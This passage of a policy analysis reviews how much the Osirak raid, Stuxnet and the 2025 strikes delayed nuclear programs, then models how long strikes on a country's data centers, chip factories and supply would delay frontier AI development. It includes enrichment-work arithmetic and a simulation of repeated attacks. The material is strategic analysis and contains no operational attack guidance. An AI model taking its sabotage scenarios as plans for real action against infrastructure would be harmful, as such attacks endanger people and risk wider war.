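| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1982 | 12 years' delay |
| France | 4 kg | 1983 | 11 years' delay |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 1984 | 10 years' delay |
| CIA | 1 kg | 1987 | 7 years' delay |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 1992 to 2012 | From 2 years' delay to 18 years' acceleration |

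These dates are for the material only. A finished weapon would have taken longer, and Reiter doubts that Iraq could have made one with as little as 5 kg. More importantly, if inspectors would have caught Iraq and France would then have cut off the fuel, the delays in the first four rows disappear, because Osirak would have produced no bomb for the raid to delay. So the dispute is more about whether inspections would have worked, and what Iraq would have done if they had, than about the reactor's capacity.

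Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's case for a substantial delay the best argued. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. However, he assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. Reiter also thinks that unsolved design problems would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

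Others think the raid was counterproductive. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Richard Betts of Columbia University, who sees no evidence of any delay and thinks the raid may have sped the program up. Braut-Hegghammer agrees with Tamsett that Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route, but thinks the raid also made it far more determined to build a bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, which found that Iraq had turned to secret enrichment by the mid-1980s because it lost the reactor and failed to replace it.

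Braut-Hegghammer's view fits the evidence best. The raid ended a project that inspectors could watch, and Iraq replaced it with one they knew nothing about. It is harder to say how much of the program's growth the raid caused, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran, believed Israel already had nuclear weapons, and might have started a secret program within a few years anyway. Reiter accepts that effective inspections could eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret, but thinks the raid made this happen sooner.

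### What finally stopped Iraq

During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites. Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that some facilities escaped partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors who arrived after the war were surprised by how extensive the program was, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

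The inspectors sent to Iraq after the 1991 war had much wider powers than the IAEA had before it, and they dismantled what they found. Sanctions limited what Iraq could buy. In January 1993 American missiles hit an enrichment plant that had survived the war largely intact, and in December 1998 American and British forces struck one more site connected with centrifuges. The investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991 and had not restarted. Preventing a restart had taken 12 years of inspections, sanctions and occasional strikes, and few countries would accept that much foreign control without first losing a war.

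### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran had a working enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges, so its program was much further along than Iraq's had been. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The worm interfered with the centrifuges' control equipment and hid this from the operators. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

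*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses IAEA inspection reports to work out what happened. The worst damage seems to have been in one of the plant's three sections.

| Period | Centrifuges | Output of low-enriched uranium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June to November 2009 | Installed total rises to a peak of 8,692, but fewer of the machines in the damaged section are enriching | Lower than in the next three months |
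| November 2009 to February 2010 | About 1,000 replaced, and 11 of the section's 18 cascades disconnected | Rises significantly |
| February to August 2010 | Six of the section's cascades still idle in August | Steady, but the plant uses more raw material for the same output |
| November 2010 | Brief halt to all enrichment, for unknown reasons | Interrupted |

Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of the centrifuges at Natanz, or nearly 900 machines, failed in a normal year, so Stuxnet broke roughly a year's worth within a few months. Iran had built the plant so that staff could replace broken machines quickly, and they seem to have given priority to the cascades that were producing uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), an excerpt from a news report, describes hundreds of new machines arriving even though sanctions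 barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

The direct loss of production may have been small. If output were proportional to the number of installed machines, losing 1,000 of 8,692 for six months would have reduced production by about three weeks' worth. If all 1,804 machines in the 11 disconnected cascades had been lost for a year, the reduction would have been two and a half months' worth. The actual effect could have been larger if fear of further sabotage made Iran expand more slowly, or smaller because many of the machines weren't enriching anyway.

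### Three assessments of the worm

In its first report on Stuxnet, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security said the attack had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but might have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without being detected. In February 2011 the Institute called the effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). It thought the worm had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

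In 2013, the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same inspection data to question the idea that cyberattacks give weak states a large advantage over strong ones. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes his view that Stuxnet had at best caused "only a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate. It adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

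Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports her reasoning that the attack made Iran protect its facilities better and led the rest of the world to believe that the program had suffered a major setback, so that Iran could "progress quietly". The security company Kaspersky Lab had suggested a setback of five years or more, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with the inspection data.

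The three agree on most of the facts but differ on how fast Iran's program would have grown without the worm. Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster, which is enough to support Albright and Lindsay's case for a modest delay. The claim that Iran gained overall is weaker because it depends on how much Iran benefited from improved security and foreign complacency, which nobody has measured. A delay of some months, with little effect on the stockpile, seems the most likely result. Stuxnet may not have caused all the damage. Albright and colleagues also considered poor manufacturing, although that would not easily explain why so many machines failed so late.

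### What the wider record can show

Several researchers have looked for a pattern across all known attacks. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, which found that some hindered a state's ability to build nuclear weapons. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes were less successful, when attackers often missed their targets or didn't know where the important ones were.

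Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and many of them are related. Fuhrmann's history of attacks on states without nuclear weapons covers only four programs, those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and several of these suffered repeated raids. Only two of the attacks took place in peacetime: Osirak, whose effect is still in dispute, and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria bulldozed the remains, and nobody has found a replacement. These two cases give little basis for generalizing about peacetime strikes.

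The attacked programs may also have been unusually easy to stop. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and were far from having a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a larger statistical study, covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programs or seriously considered it, but it examines why states attack rather than how much delay attacks cause. A program that slows after a raid might have slowed anyway. Hymans (2023) calls the record of military strikes "mixed" and points out that the spread of nuclear weapons had begun to slow at least 20 years before international inspections became strict.

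Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state at an early stage may decide that starting again is too expensive, particularly if foreign suppliers withdraw. A state that has mastered the technology has more to lose by giving up and needs less time to rebuild, so an attack may lead it to speed up. Syria fits the first description, Iran after Stuxnet is closer to the second, and Iraq was somewhere in between. These three cases are consistent with the pattern but too few to establish it.

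### How attacked programs adapt

Recovery is quickest when a state has spare parts, as long as they last. Iraq had no spare reactor and could not buy one, but Iran could build replacement centrifuges from materials it already had. The Institute, as quoted in the Iran Times, thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of the centrifuges used at Natanz. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. A second and third attack of the same size could have done much more harm than the first, unless Iran had found new suppliers or switched to a different centrifuge model.

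Changing the technical route takes much longer. Nine years after the Osirak raid, Iraq still had only one working centrifuge. But the new route was harder to attack because it didn't depend on a single large, well-known building.

Secrecy protected Iraq's program from bombs and inspectors, but it also meant that Iraq had to buy equipment covertly and do without the open foreign help that had come with Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer describes the program as grossly inefficient, though secrecy was probably only one of the reasons. An attacker also risks assuming that the program is over and no longer looking for it. After 1981 many people thought Iraq's nuclear ambitions were over, and Barzashka believes Stuxnet created a similar illusion about Iran.

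Stronger political will is the most important change in Iraq's case and the hardest to measure. Saddam gave the program money, staff and a clear goal after the raid, whereas Syria's government seems to have given up. Iran had already committed itself to enrichment before Stuxnet, so the worm could have less effect on its political will. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected that Iran could rebuild bombed facilities fairly quickly because it had the skilled people, and the strikes of June 2025 tested that prediction.

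## How far has Iran's nuclear program recovered since the 2025 strikes?

So far, Iran has not rebuilt its bombed facilities as quickly as Fuhrmann and Kreps expected. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three plants where it was known to be enriching uranium. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that any was running again. But most of Iran's highly enriched uranium probably survived, and Iran has been fortifying a site deep inside a mountain. Nobody outside the country knows how many centrifuges it has left or whether a fourth enrichment plant works.

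### What Iran had and what the strikes hit

Before the strikes, Iran enriched uranium at two plants in Natanz, one large and one experimental, and at a third inside a mountain at Fordow. A complex at Isfahan turned uranium into reactor fuel and into the gas that centrifuges process. Iran also stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels there.

Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025. The United States joined on June 22 and struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bunker busters on Fordow and Natanz, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, plus an unfinished reactor at Khondab. The attacks did not hit 13 other facilities that Iran had declared.

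The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,040 kg of enriched uranium in gas form when the attacks began. Most was enriched to 5% or less, but 184 kg was enriched to up to 20% and 440.9 kg to up to 60%. The agency considers that a state might make a bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The 60% stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by that measure.

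This stock matters so much because most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant splits an amount *F* of uranium into a product *P* and waste *W*, the work is

*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), with V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)),

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the original material. The table applies this to 25 kg of 90% uranium. The times assume a single cascade of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges, each doing about 5 SWU a year.

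| Starting material | Amount needed | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work | Time for one cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,500 kg | 0.3% | 4,800 SWU | 5½ years |
| Enriched to 5% | 520 kg | 0.7% | 1,080 SWU | 15 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 44 kg | 20% | 56 SWU | 3½ weeks |

Real times would be longer, because staff would have to build and adjust the cascade, then turn the gas into metal and make a weapon. But Iran had already done about 99% of the enrichment for ten bombs, and a small hidden plant could do the rest. Wrecking the large plants therefore does much less to prevent a bomb than destroying the enriched uranium would.

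### Estimates of the damage

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program. Other officials soon gave more cautious assessments, which differed from one another. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) describes the first, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and leaked within three days of the strikes. The last row of the table comes from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters article in the Miami Herald that relies on three unnamed people who knew the intelligence.

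| Date of estimate | Who made it | Estimate | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 24, 2025 | DIA (leaked) | A few months | Setback to the program |
| June 25, 2025 | John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Years | Rebuilding several key facilities |
| June 29, 2025 | Rafael Grossi, director general of the IAEA | Months, or less | Getting a few cascades to enrich again |
| July 2, 2025 | Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | One to two years | Setback to the program |
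| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Enriching enough uranium for a bomb and building it |

Several of these estimates can be true together because they measure different things. Iran might have been able to restart a few cascades in months, build a bomb in a year, and restore its whole enrichment industry only after many years. The estimates from the DIA and Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, are harder to reconcile because both covered the whole program. The DIA had only a few days to study the damage. Parnell had another week's evidence, but he worked for an administration that had promised a great success.

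The intelligence agencies' figures imply that the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, though the extremes of both ranges mean the increase could be anywhere from three to nine months. The total time is counted from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so it doesn't shrink while Iran waits, and it isn't a forecast of when Iran will have one.

### Inspectors

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on November 20, after the agency's board passed a resolution asking for information on its uranium. Iran did let inspectors into the sites that had not been bombed, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of these at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to the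 IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a second, longer war against Iran, and inspections stopped again. Since then, inspectors are reported to have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the situation in June as a near-total loss of monitoring.

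Inspectors have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when Israel attacked. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material. It also doesn't know the plant's exact location, so inspectors can't check Iran's claim that attacks hit it too.

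The two sides were no closer to an agreement in late 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting in November. They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's program. Iran is legally bound to admit inspectors, but it has reason to fear that an accurate list of what survived would help its enemies choose targets.

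### The missing uranium

Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. They now can't say where any of it is. The Miami Herald reports that the IAEA believes about half was in the Isfahan tunnels. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* adds that the agency and Western governments think most of the stock is intact.

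Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in early 2026. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, sealing the tunnels or doing something unrelated. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026), citing CNN, reports that in June Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances. American intelligence sources said this would make it harder for anyone to remove or destroy the uranium, and might let Iran claim that it couldn't reach the uranium either. Iran knows where the mines are, but the blocked tunnels would still slow it down if it wanted the uranium quickly.

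The United States considered sending soldiers to take the uranium from Isfahan, but there is no sign that it did. Negotiations have not led to its removal either. Iranian officials reject sending it abroad, and Trump said in November he saw no need for a nuclear deal, according to the International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

### More strikes and more tunnels

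The 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials, but it added little to the damage at nuclear sites. American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership and conventional military, while Israel hit several nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) notes that the agency's assessment had hardly changed three months after the war began. The American estimate that Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb had not changed either.

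Some analysts told Reuters that few important nuclear targets were left that bombs could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, thinks the uranium is probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach.

A truce in April and a preliminary deal in June did not settle the dispute. The two sides were exchanging attacks again in September, and in late November Trump was threatening to resume large-scale strikes. He said one target would be Pickaxe Mountain, a site up to 100 metres underground and a little over a mile from Natanz.

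Iran has described Pickaxe Mountain as a centrifuge factory since 2021, but Western intelligence agencies suspect that it is also building an enrichment plant there (FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026)). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any time in the site's history. Workers strengthened the tunnel entrances, paved roads and cleared away excavated rock. Satellite images can't show what is inside, so the study could neither confirm nor rule out an Israeli intelligence claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain (CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026)). At the end of November, Trump said the United States had not seen "any real activity" there recently.

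A second underground site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, is even harder to interpret. Construction there became visible in December 2025, and by November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", while an analyst at another think tank told Newsweek that it looks like a missile base. Iran builds both nuclear sites and missile bases in mountains, so the tunnels alone are weak evidence that its nuclear program is recovering.

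### Which estimates have held up?

Ratcliffe's estimate for the large plants fits the evidence best so far. Iranian officials said in late 2025 that the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Seventeen months after the strikes, nobody has reported that either site is enriching again. The DIA's estimate of a few months now looks too short as a forecast of when the known plants would be running again.

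However, this doesn't show that Iran was unable to rebuild faster. It may have held back because it expected the United States and Israel to bomb whatever it repaired, as they have repeatedly threatened to do. Fuhrmann and Kreps could still be right that Iran has the skills to rebuild quickly. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in December 2026 that Iranian expertise would make it possible to rebuild the damaged sites, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. However, he would probably have said so even if it were false.

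Trump's claim of obliteration looks wrong if it meant the whole program, because the most valuable part probably survived. Grossi's estimate is impossible to judge, because it describes what Iran *could* do, and a few cascades in a tunnel would be easy to hide. The IAEA hasn't had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so Iran may have had spare machines that were never at Natanz or Fordow. The agency also can't confirm that enrichment has stopped.

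The Pentagon's estimated setback of one to two years would have ended between June 2026 and June 2027. The second war makes this estimate almost untestable, since any further delay could be due to the new strikes or to fear of more. The American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb is slightly more informative. If Iran had been steadily repairing its program, that estimate should have fallen by May 2026, and it didn't. Either Iran had made little progress or American agencies, which also lacked inspectors' reports, had failed to detect it.

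### Comparing nuclear and AI programs

Each main part of Iran's program has a rough counterpart in a frontier AI effort.

| Nuclear part | AI part | Similarity | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enriched uranium | Weights | A lot of past work in a small object | Only weights can multiply at almost no cost |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Thousands of similar machines working together | Companies sell chips commercially |
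| Enrichment halls | Data centers | House and power the machines | Data centers need far more electricity |
| Scientists | Researchers | Skills that take years to learn | AI models can do some of the researchers' work |

The closest parallel is between Iran's enriched uranium and a model's weights. The gas containing 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 650 kg, so one truck could carry it all, much as one large hard disk can hold a checkpoint. In both cases an attacker can destroy the machines and leave most of their past output untouched. But weights are much harder to eliminate because they are easy to copy. Iran can move or divide its uranium, but it can't make a second stock without enriching again. Each bomb would also use up about 44 kg, while running a model doesn't use up its weights. If Iran handed over its uranium, inspectors could weigh it and compare the total with their records,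 but a state that handed over its weights could secretly keep a copy.

A state can normally buy AI chips from companies that make millions of them, whereas sanctions bar Iran from buying nuclear equipment. An AI program should therefore be easier to rebuild than Iran's nuclear program, provided the state can still buy chips. A state that loses its suppliers could be worse off than Iran, because Iran makes its own centrifuges and no country can quickly learn to make advanced chips.

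Iran would also need far fewer surviving machines to finish a bomb's uranium than an AI developer would need to train a new frontier model. A single cascade of 174 centrifuges could finish enriching the uranium for a bomb in under a month, so an attacker who destroyed 99% of Iran's machines might still fail. A few hundred AI chips could run an existing model for some users, but they could not train a new frontier model in any useful time. Destroying most of the machines therefore works better against AI than against enrichment if the aim is to stop the next advance, but it works poorly if the surviving model is already dangerous.

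A data center is much harder to hide than a small enrichment plant because it uses far more electricity. Modern commercial enrichment plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Even if Iran's centrifuges needed four times as much, one cascade would draw only about 20 kilowatts on average, about the same as three of the eight-chip servers that Yandex probably had to move. A 500 MW training site needs 25,000 times as much power and has to get rid of the heat. Iran can put a cascade in a tunnel that satellites can't see into. A state could hide model weights in the same tunnel, but to bury a frontier training cluster it would have to bring in enough electricity for a city, and outsiders would probably notice the power lines and cooling equipment.

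Iran's nuclear scientists and an AI company's staff both have tacit knowledge that bombing a factory cannot remove. But Israel also killed many of Iran's scientists, so Iran's slow recovery does not clearly show how fast experts could rebuild after losing only their equipment. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and thinks the killings make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. AI researchers would face less of this uncertainty because they can test their skills on small models.

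The threat of another attack may explain more of Iran's slow recovery than any of these parts. The United States and Israel have flown over Iran with little to stop them, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither would be true of a strike on the United States or China. An attacker might hit their data centers once, but returning every few months to hit the replacements would be far more dangerous. Both countries would also have a commercial reason to rebuild at once, because their companies use the same chips to serve customers, whereas Iran loses little money by leaving its centrifuge halls in ruins.

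Delay also matters less to a nuclear program than to a frontier AI program. The design of a basic nuclear weapon hasn't needed to change since 1945, and Iran's 60% uranium will be as useful in 2036 as it was in 2025. Iran would still have a nuclear weapon if it finished one five years late. An AI program that took two years to regain its old abilities would have fallen behind its rivals, and its surviving weights and chips would lose value every month. But it could catch up partly by buying faster chips than the ones it lost, reading its rivals' papers and downloading the models they publish, whereas Iran has to enrich all its uranium itself.

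## How much delay would a strike cause?

A single strike on a country's data centers would probably delay its next big advance in AI by months, even if it destroyed most of the country's compute, as long as new chips kept arriving. If the country also lost its chip supply, the delay would more likely be one to four years. Both estimates depend mainly on how fast the stock of chips is growing, so we begin with a calculation that considers only chips.

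### One strike on a growing stock

Suppose a country's compute would normally grow by a factor *g* each year, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. If new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, then after *t* years the country has *g*^*t* − *f* times the compute it had just before the attack. It is back at the old level when this equals 1, which happens at

*t* = ln(1 + *f*) / ln *g*.

The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, so this example uses *g* = 3. If the attack destroys 90% of the country's stock, the country is back to its old level in about 7 months. After one year it has 2.1 times its old stock, which it would have reached about 4 months sooner without the attack. After two years it has 8.1 times its old stock and is about 1 month behind.

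If only a fraction *d* of the new chips arrive, the country has (1 − *f*) + *d*(*g*^*t* − 1) times its old stock after *t* years. With 90% destroyed and deliveries cut to a tenth of the old schedule, this comes to 0.1 × 3^*t*. The country then needs about 25 months to regain its old stock. It also stays that far behind, because it always has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

| Share destroyed | Old stock regained, normal deliveries | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Old stock regained, deliveries at a tenth |
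| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 months | 2 months | Under 1 month | 20 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 24 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month | 25 months |

Losing chip deliveries delays the country far more than losing installed chips. Even if the attack destroyed no installed chips, a 90% cut in deliveries would put the country 10 months behind after one year and 18 months behind after two.

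With normal deliveries, the country only has to finish the data centers it was already building for the new chips to recover this quickly, without rebuilding anything. That would be harder if many of those data centers were extra halls on the campuses the attacker hit. Some chips would then wait in storage until builders found room and power for them, which could take five months to a couple of years.

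The calculation also treats capability as depending only on the number of chips in the country. A real program could do more with the surviving chips by improving its algorithms or taking chips from other users. But it would have fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Adding better algorithms

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A new method that trains an equally good model with half the calculations doubles effective compute without any new chips. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which measures an improvement by the increase in scale that would have had the same effect.

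Suppose the stock of chips triples every year and better algorithms also make each chip three times as useful. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. A country left with a tenth of its planned compute would need ln 10 / ln 9 years, or about 13 months, to make up the difference, which is half the delay calculated from chips alone.

This assumes that researchers with a tenth of the compute make progress as fast as before, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that algorithmic progress falls to a fraction *r* of its normal pace, and that the next big advance was *T* years away. The country reaches it after *t* years, where

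(1 + *r*) × ln 3 × *t* = 2 × ln 3 × *T* + ln 10.

The delay is *t* − *T*.

| Algorithmic progress after the attack | Delay if the advance was one year away | Delay if it was two years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues at full pace | 13 months | 13 months |
| Falls to half | 21 months | 25 months |
| Falls to a third | 25 months | 31 months |
| Stops | 37 months | 49 months |

When chips are scarce, how well research survives matters about as much as how many chips survive. A slowdown in research also adds more delay the further away the goal is, whereas the missing chips add a fixed amount.

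The threefold annual gain is an assumption. Some improvements that work well in small models help large ones much less, so the gains that persist as models scale up may be smaller. If they were 1.5-fold a year, the delay in the first row would be 18 months.

### A simulation of strikes on compute

The most detailed public estimate comes from a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute. Its author wrote a longer paper on the method and released the code, so anyone can run it with other assumptions. Each run has four steps:

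1. Choose a target in effective compute, such as the amount needed for superintelligence or for AI that does AI research better than any human. The thresholds come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.
2. Project each country's compute without an attack. A forecast by Romeo Dean supplies the growth of the world's stock. Epoch AI's data on large clusters supply most of the rest, including how each country's chips are spread over its sites.
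3. Estimate how fast algorithms improve at each level of compute, using another AI Futures Project model. More compute speeds up progress because people can run more experiments and AI can do more of the research.
4. Remove some of the compute, repeat the projection, and measure how much later the country reaches the target.

The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip factories, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the government pools the surviving chips.

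| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal, against data centers | 50 to 90% of installed compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against supply | Leading chip and chip-packaging factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and factories together | A similar peak, but later attacks still work |
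| Maximal | The same, then 90% of new compute every month | The strongest effect |

The author puts the delay at roughly one to five years across the scenarios. When the strike came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was never more than about three years. By then, AI is doing so much of the research that algorithms improve very quickly, so the state can make up for lost chips sooner. In every scenario, a state determined to continue eventually reached the target.

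### New chips, pooled chips and repeated attacks

In the simulation, as in the simple calculation, a single strike on data centers causes little delay because new supply soon exceeds the compute lost. Newer chips are also faster, so each one replaces several old ones.

An attack on factories instead removes compute that doesn't exist yet, which is most of the compute a fast-growing program will ever use. This works well while the goal is far off. If the country already has enough chips to reach the goal, stopping new ones causes no delay, and the attacker has to destroy installed chips as well. In the simple calculation, a country that needs only its present stock is not delayed by a 90% cut in deliveries, but is delayed by 25 months if the attack also destroys 90% of its installed chips. This is why the medium strike remains effective later in the program than an attack on factories alone.

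Pooling compute in one company offsets much of the damage. In the simulation, the government gives the leading company 90% of all surviving compute and of all compute added later. The company stops serving customers, which had taken 37% of its compute, and uses all its compute for research and development. If the government does this in the same month as a medium strike, the delay almost disappears.

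OpenAI's research used about 7.5% of American compute at the end of 2025. If an attack had destroyed 90% of the nation's compute and OpenAI had received 90% of what survived, it would have had 9% of the original total for research, a fifth more than it used before the attack.

Pooling could even leave the project better off than if nobody had attacked. Suppose an attack cuts deliveries by 90% but destroys no installed chips, as a blockade of Taiwan might. Pooling would raise the leading project's research compute from 7.5% of the national stock to 90%, twelve times as much. Even if pooled chips were only half as useful as its own, the project would stay ahead of its original path for more than two years.

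However, these comparisons assume that the government had not pooled its chips before the attack. A government making an all-out bid for superintelligence might have done that already, so the simulation probably overstates how much pooling afterward would help in that situation.

Repeated attacks cause the longest delay because they keep new chips from replacing those lost. If the attacker destroys 90% of the installed compute and then 90% of everything new, the country stays at a tenth of its planned compute, which puts it 25 months behind. If factory damage has also cut deliveries to a tenth, only 1% of the planned new chips survive. Regaining the old stock then takes about four years in the simple calculation, and the country ends up a little over four years behind. The attacks would have to continue throughout, and against a nuclear-armed state each one would risk a much larger war.

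### Would the money keep coming?

In the simulation, the country keeps building as fast as it had planned. Its author concedes that an attack would scare off private investors and insurers, and says the results apply to a government that pays whatever it takes to stay on schedule. The US government could do this, but it would have to take on an enormous expense in the middle of a crisis.

Less investment would lengthen the delay. If deliveries fell to half the old schedule after a 90% loss, the country would regain its old stock in 11 months instead of 7, and it would stay about 8 months behind the old schedule instead of nearly catching up. A permanent fall in growth would be worse. Suppose the stock had been on course to reach nine times its old size in two years. If deliveries after the attack were enough for a yearly doubling instead of a tripling, it would reach that size about 16 months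 late instead of one.

Extra funding would shorten the delay by less than a funding cut would lengthen it, because total chip output is hard to raise quickly. The simulation also covers only attacks on compute. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the threat behind MAIM as extending to the energy infrastructure that training needs. Damaged power plants would lengthen the delay by keeping new chips idle.

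### How much compute could an attacker destroy?

A strike would probably destroy less than 90% of the United States' compute. The simulation's author expects that an attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and factories. But even the 86 large sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide held less than half of all compute in September 2026. If an attack destroyed 40% of American compute and deliveries continued, the country would regain its old stock in less than four months and be less than two months behind after a year.

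China's compute is harder to estimate. The simulation starts from an estimate that China has about 14% of the world's compute. It lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike because the author expects tighter controls on imports, smuggling and rented chips. Roughly 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, which is close to the lower figure.

Slow growth makes a proportional loss harder to recover from, though a small share alone does not. If China's stock only doubled each year, replacing a 90% loss would take 11 months with normal deliveries and 40 months with deliveries cut to a tenth of normal. China's deliveries would also be easier to cut, since much of its compute comes from American-designed chips. For both reasons, the same proportional loss would probably delay China longer than the United States.

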